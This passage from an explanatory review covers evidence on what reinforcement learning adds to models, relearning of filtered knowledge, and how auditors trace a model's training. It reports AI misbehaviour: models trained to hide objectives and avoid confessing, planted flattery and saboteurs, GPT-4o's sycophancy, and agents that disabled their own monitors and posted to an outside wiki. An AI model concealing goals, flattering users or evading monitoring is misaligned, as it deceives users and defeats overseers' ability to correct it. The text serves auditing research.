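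Lucky sampling can't easily explain this. The starting model failed all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. But it was an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3, not a base model, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning added to a model that developers had already fine-tuned. The skill may also be a new combination of older ones, since the puzzles resemble problems about simple abstract machines that computer science texts discuss at length. Sun and colleagues found that trained models coped fairly well with harder versions of familiar tasks and new combinations of skills, but struggled when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) likewise found that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training task and then fall back on a brittle one elsewhere.

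Cai and colleagues overcame the lack of reward in another way. They repeatedly found problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to a few of them, and continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The combined training extended what the models could solve in that many attempts, but the teacher supplied outside information, as in distillation, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone created the ability. Training a model on the same solutions without the later reinforcement learning would help separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from that of reinforcement learning.

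Studies of models' internals have not settled the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning mostly amplified features from the base model, but that 13 features had no measurable link with reasoning at the first few checkpoints and a clear one by the end. The paper interprets these as behaviours built from scratch, though training could instead have repurposed existing features. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors and concluded that reinforcement learning changed the output probabilities, not these representations. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right.

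### Why the two sides get different answers

The choice of task explains much of the disagreement. Mathematics and common programming languages are plentiful in pre-training data, so a base model probably solves many such problems on some attempts. It has seen far less that would help with an invented puzzle language. Yue and colleagues tested the familiar kind of task, and Sun, Cao and colleagues tested the invented kind, so their results don't contradict each other.

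The answer also depends on how many attempts the base model gets. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, its pass@256 is only 0.3%, so the problem would usually count as beyond it. With 100,000 attempts, its chance of solving the problem at least once would be 63%. There is no natural limit to set on the number of attempts. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so with unlimited attempts every ability would count as already there.

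Sampling settings can hide abilities that the base model already has. Yue and colleagues, like many others, used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95. At each step, this method keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and discards the rest. If a solution needs a discarded token, the model will never produce that solution, even in a million attempts. A finding that the base model can't solve a problem may therefore hold only for those settings.

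Undisclosed pre-training data creates uncertainty for both sides. Many of these experiments use Qwen models, whose full training data outsiders can't inspect. When such a base model solves a competition problem, it may have learned general methods, trained on long solutions written by other models, or seen the same problem before. The ability counts as "already there" in all three cases, though its origins are very different. To support the view that fine-tuning creates abilities, Sun and colleagues argue that solutions to the original Manufactoria game existed online only as images and that the language they used in their version was new. This makes copying unlikely, but outsiders can't search the pre-training data for other text that taught the same kind of reasoning.

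The answer may also depend on model size. *LUMOS* (2026) found that reinforcement learning outperformed supervised fine-tuning by a wide margin in models with 7 billion weights, but by much less at 32 billion. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning builds abilities in small models and mainly makes sampling more efficient in large ones. The narrower gap is weak evidence for this, because supervised fine-tuning may have worked better in the larger model.

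### Removing knowledge and seeing how fast it returns

Another way to test whether an ability is still in a model is to suppress it and measure how quickly further training brings it back. Jain and colleagues did this with the ability to write plot twists. Larger experiments compare filtering, which removes text containing certain knowledge from the corpus before pre-training, with unlearning, which tries to remove that knowledge after the model has learned it.

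Rathi and Radford did this for medicine with models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did it for biology with a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. Both used an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject. They then trained the models on that subject until their loss matched that of a model with nothing removed. Rathi and Radford report their results relative to unlearning.

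| How the researchers removed the subject | Medical text needed to recover | Biology text needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after pre-training | 1 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 times as much | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering documents on related subjects too | not tested | 92 million tokens |
| Not training the model to predict medical tokens | 3 times as much | not tested |
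| Replacing medical tokens with a blank | 13 times as much | not tested |

Unlearned knowledge returned fastest in both experiments, even though the unlearned medical model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models. A model's performance on a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge of it the model has kept.

The advantage of filtering documents ranged from 1.5 times in one experiment to about 6.5 times in the other. Rathi and Radford also cite work by O'Brien and others (2025), in which a filtered model with 6.9 billion weights resisted retraining ten times better than the best safeguards added afterwards. One likely reason for the small effect in medicine is that documents on other subjects still contained medical passages. On medical text, the model with filtered documents did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power.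 The model with blanked-out tokens did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th. Knowledge described as "filtered from pre-training" can therefore range from nearly absent to partly learned.

When knowledge returns much faster than in a filtered control, earlier training must have left something useful behind. The speed doesn't show which stage of training did so, because knowledge learned in fine-tuning and then suppressed might return just as quickly. In these experiments, the researchers knew the source because they had done the pre-training themselves. Without a control, fast relearning is hard to distinguish from learning the subject for the first time, since a large model trained on related subjects may pick it up quickly.

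Slow recovery of an ability doesn't prove that a model never saw the relevant text either. Shilov and colleagues developed a method that directs what a model learns from biology articles into a small reserved part of the network during pre-training, then deletes that part. A model trained this way saw all the biology articles, yet it needed 92 million tokens to recover, the same as the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

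## What can an auditor establish about a model's training history?

An auditor with more access to a model can make stronger claims about where an unwanted behaviour came from. The auditor may be a regulator, an outside researcher or a member of the developer's own staff, and has to work with whatever the developer will share. The public can usually see only a model's answers, while the developer has the weights, the saved checkpoints, the training data and the computers to train the model again.

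| What the auditor can use | Strongest claim about origin | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Training probably dealt with an unusual subject, because the model keeps bringing it up | The subject came from fine-tuning |
| Weights | A fact probably came late in training, if models with a known history show the same signs | The behaviour was absent before fine-tuning |
| Weights and the base model | The difference between the two models arose after the base checkpoint | Particular fine-tuning examples caused the difference |
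| Intermediate checkpoints | The behaviour appeared between two saved versions | The data from that interval would have produced it without the earlier training |
| Training data | The data contained certain examples, which are the likeliest candidates | The model would have behaved differently without them |
| The means to retrain | Removing certain data changes the behaviour by a measured amount | The amount would be the same with a different recipe for the other stages |

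An auditor can gain access in a different order. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that finding when a behaviour appeared requires earlier versions of the model, and a placebo test requires a second fine-tuned model, but neither requires the weights. An auditor who could only question these models could still compare their answers.

An auditor who has no earlier version of the model to compare can also miss part of what fine-tuning changed. In their experiment with harmful medical advice, Ciaperoni and colleagues listed the 20 internal features that fine-tuning had changed most. Eight had become weaker, and none of those eight was among the fine-tuned model's 20 most active features, so an auditor who looked only at the most active features would have missed them.

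### Four teams and a hidden objective

Auditors of real models rarely find out whether they were right. Marks and others (2025) therefore held an auditing game, in which one group builds a model with a known problem and other people try to find it. The first group trained a model on synthetic documents about invented biases of reward models, then trained it to act on many of those biases, and finally trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also acted on biases that appeared only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

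Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model and did not find the objective.

This result suggests that access matters, but with only four teams, differences in skill could also explain it. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success doesn't show how much the weights or the data contributed. They also didn't need to retrain the model to confirm the cause, because the organisers already knew it.

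Unlike people, AI agents can play the same auditing game repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving the game. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so it might do less well on a new one.

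### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the game to 56 models. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies trained on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, type of training data and method of discouraging confession.

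An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous standard. The agent could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it also had one extra tool. The table gives its success rate in some of these set-ups.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
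| Text for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Opening words that the model has to continue | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote varied prompts. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that inspect or alter activations helped with some models but never matched the best prompting methods overall. None of the set-ups included the training data or a tool for comparing a model with the original Llama, so the benchmark mostly tests the first two levels of access.

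Making a model write the user's side of a conversation can provide evidence about its training. In one test, models had been deliberately trained to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An auditing agent rarely discovered this behaviour through ordinary chat. When the agent had the models write users' messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the two models trained less strongly against confessing.

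One of those two models had learned the behaviour from conversations in which the training loss covered only the assistant's replies. It was not trained directly to predict the users' messages, but it still produced messages like them. Generated text can therefore reflect a model's training data without copying anything the model learned to predict.

The training method also affected how easy a behaviour was to find. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time with models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training. Failing to find a hidden behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that a model has none, especially if the auditor doesn't know how the developer trained it.

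A model's own confession is also poor evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) instructs its auditing agent to look for consistency instead. According to the instructions, a model with a planted behaviour tends to name the same specific behaviour repeatedly, whereas scattered or generic claims suggest that it has none. Even a consistent confession would only describe the behaviour, not the training that produced it.

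In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on models that did not deliberately try to evade it. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to undermine Anthropic's work. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, correctly identified all five within two hours. The agent's own report and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs, because the agent lost evidence from individual conversations when it combined thousands of them.

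Both harmless versions in that test misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released Claude model. A comparison with the released model would therefore have made all five versions look suspicious. It would have shown that their extra training had changed them, but not that anyone had trained them to do harm.

### How planted behaviours differ from accidents

These auditing games have a correct answer because someone planted one behaviour and recorded how. A behaviour that arose by accident may have several causes, and perhaps none of them would produce it alone. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models were narrowly fine-tuned, which may affect a small and easily interpreted part of a model. A behaviour that developed gradually over broad training might be much harder to find.

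On the other hand, planted behaviours can be harder to find than accidental ones, because researchers train the models to hide them. An accidental habit may be visible to anyone who uses the model, and the difficulty is then to explain it. Still, the model in the original game went beyond the biases it had practised, much as accidental behaviours can spread beyond the situations developers trained on.

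The games also do little to test claims about origin. Sheshadri and colleagues count an answer as correct if it identifies the behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know which training produced it. They did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an auditor might find a real problem from Llama's earlier training and still be marked wrong.

### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

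Developers investigating their own models have the fullest access. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had judged each change beneficial by itself but believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

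Suppose the reward for a balanced answer is 3 points higher than the reward for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 1.2 points towards flattery. It would take all three changes to give the flattering answer the higher reward.

| Changes in the update | Lead of the balanced answer | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | Balanced |
| Any one | 1.8 | Balanced |
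| Any two | 0.6 | Balanced |
| All three | −0.6 | Flattering |

Each change looks harmless when the developer tests it separately, but the problem needs all of them, because removing any one from the full update would restore the balanced answer. Their effects on the reward scores add up, but their effects on behaviour depend on one another, since the preferred answer switches only when the balanced answer's lead in reward score falls below zero.

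To learn from experiments which changes caused the sycophancy, a developer would have to train models with different combinations of them. Three changes have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024. OpenAI reported no such experiments and wrote only that the changes "may have played a part". The return to the earlier version is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it does not show which part. Better records of earlier tests might not have answered that question either, because OpenAI had no deployment test that specifically tracked sycophancy.

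Part of the cause of a model's behavior may lie outside its weights. ChatGPT can store information about a user and supply it to the model in later conversations. OpenAI had seen this memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. An auditor who tested the model without stored memories could miss this effect.

### How goblins spread from a reward

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigated a less serious problem in more detail. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

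The investigators first found that the habit was concentrated in the "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT offered at the time and which used an instruction to be playful. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction could explain part of this difference.

They then examined the reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, this reward tended to give higher scores to answers that contained the creature words than to answers to the same task without them. This is much better evidence for a cause in reinforcement learning, because it identifies an incentive that training would have acted on.

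OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instruction was present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The investigators also found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. They suggest a loop in which reinforcement learning makes the words more common, the model's answers become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

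Attributing the habit of mentioning goblins to a single training stage would therefore be misleading. An auditor who looked only at GPT-5.5 might blame its supervised fine-tuning data, but models trained partly by reinforcement learning had probably written some of that data. Earlier training must also have contributed by making the model mention goblins occasionally in the first place.

OpenAI's account doesn't compare two models that differ only in the reward, so another change during the same training could have raised mentions of creatures both with and without the Nerdy instruction. The reward scores still make OpenAI's explanation considerably more likely. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. Even with a model trained after both repairs, an auditor couldn't tell how much each had helped.

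### When the developer has no explanation

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened systems meant to monitor them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do this. OpenAI had full access but said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that investigators had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. An investigator would look for different training data in each case. Eagerness might come from rewards for finishing tasks, for example, while evasion might come from rewards that the agents could earn more easily without a monitor. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, which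 could show which behaviour needs explaining before anyone tries to trace it.

Investigators can also start from a known training error and look for its effects. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, during reinforcement learning. Such grading could teach models to write reasoning that earns good scores, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring them. OpenAI found no clear reduction in its usefulness but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

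Outsiders have much less to work with. METR, which evaluates AI systems, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from developers' publications and confidential reports. It found that the public material on many incidents contained very little information, and it warns that companies may have missed or not reported far more severe ones. The first full account of an incident sometimes comes from outside the company. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not publicly disclosed this. Researchers could not tell from the edit history which part of the agents' training had made them write the posts.

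### What the law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. In the official template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they used data from users or other models. The template covers fine-tuning as well as pre-training. An auditor can learn from the summary that a developer used a certain source, but it doesn't include the documents, so the auditor can't search them for a phrase or score individual examples for influence. Developers also don't have to connect any source with a behaviour.

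Developers must keep more detailed technical documentation for the authorities, including their training methods, main design choices and the origin of their data. This documentation could help a regulator decide which experiments to request, but it can't replace those experiments.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved its internal use of the model. It does not have to explain how training led to the behaviour. The state keeps these reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries.

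New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but requires much the same information. A developer could hardly retrain a large model in that time to find the cause, and OpenAI's goblin investigation took months. Short deadlines help warn the authorities, but an account of training would have to come later.

Ciaperoni and colleagues describe the legal duties as much stronger, arguing that European, Chinese and US state rules now require developers to document what changed in a model and the causal chain behind any serious incident. Their view depends partly on which causal chain they mean. A developer might show that a user asked for medical advice, the model told him to wait, and the delay in treatment harmed him. That would explain the incident but not why the model gave the advice.

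The strongest support for their reading comes from the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. For the most capable models, it calls for a root cause analysis of serious incidents, including the factors that contributed to the model's output. A fault in training could be one of those factors, but the code gives inputs and failed safeguards as examples. It also doesn't require a developer to retrain the model or run a placebo test.

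The EU and American state rules do not require the causal account of training that Ciaperoni and colleagues want. Their recommendations also suggest this, since they urge regulators to make developers use reproducible comparisons between versions when reporting on substantial changes.
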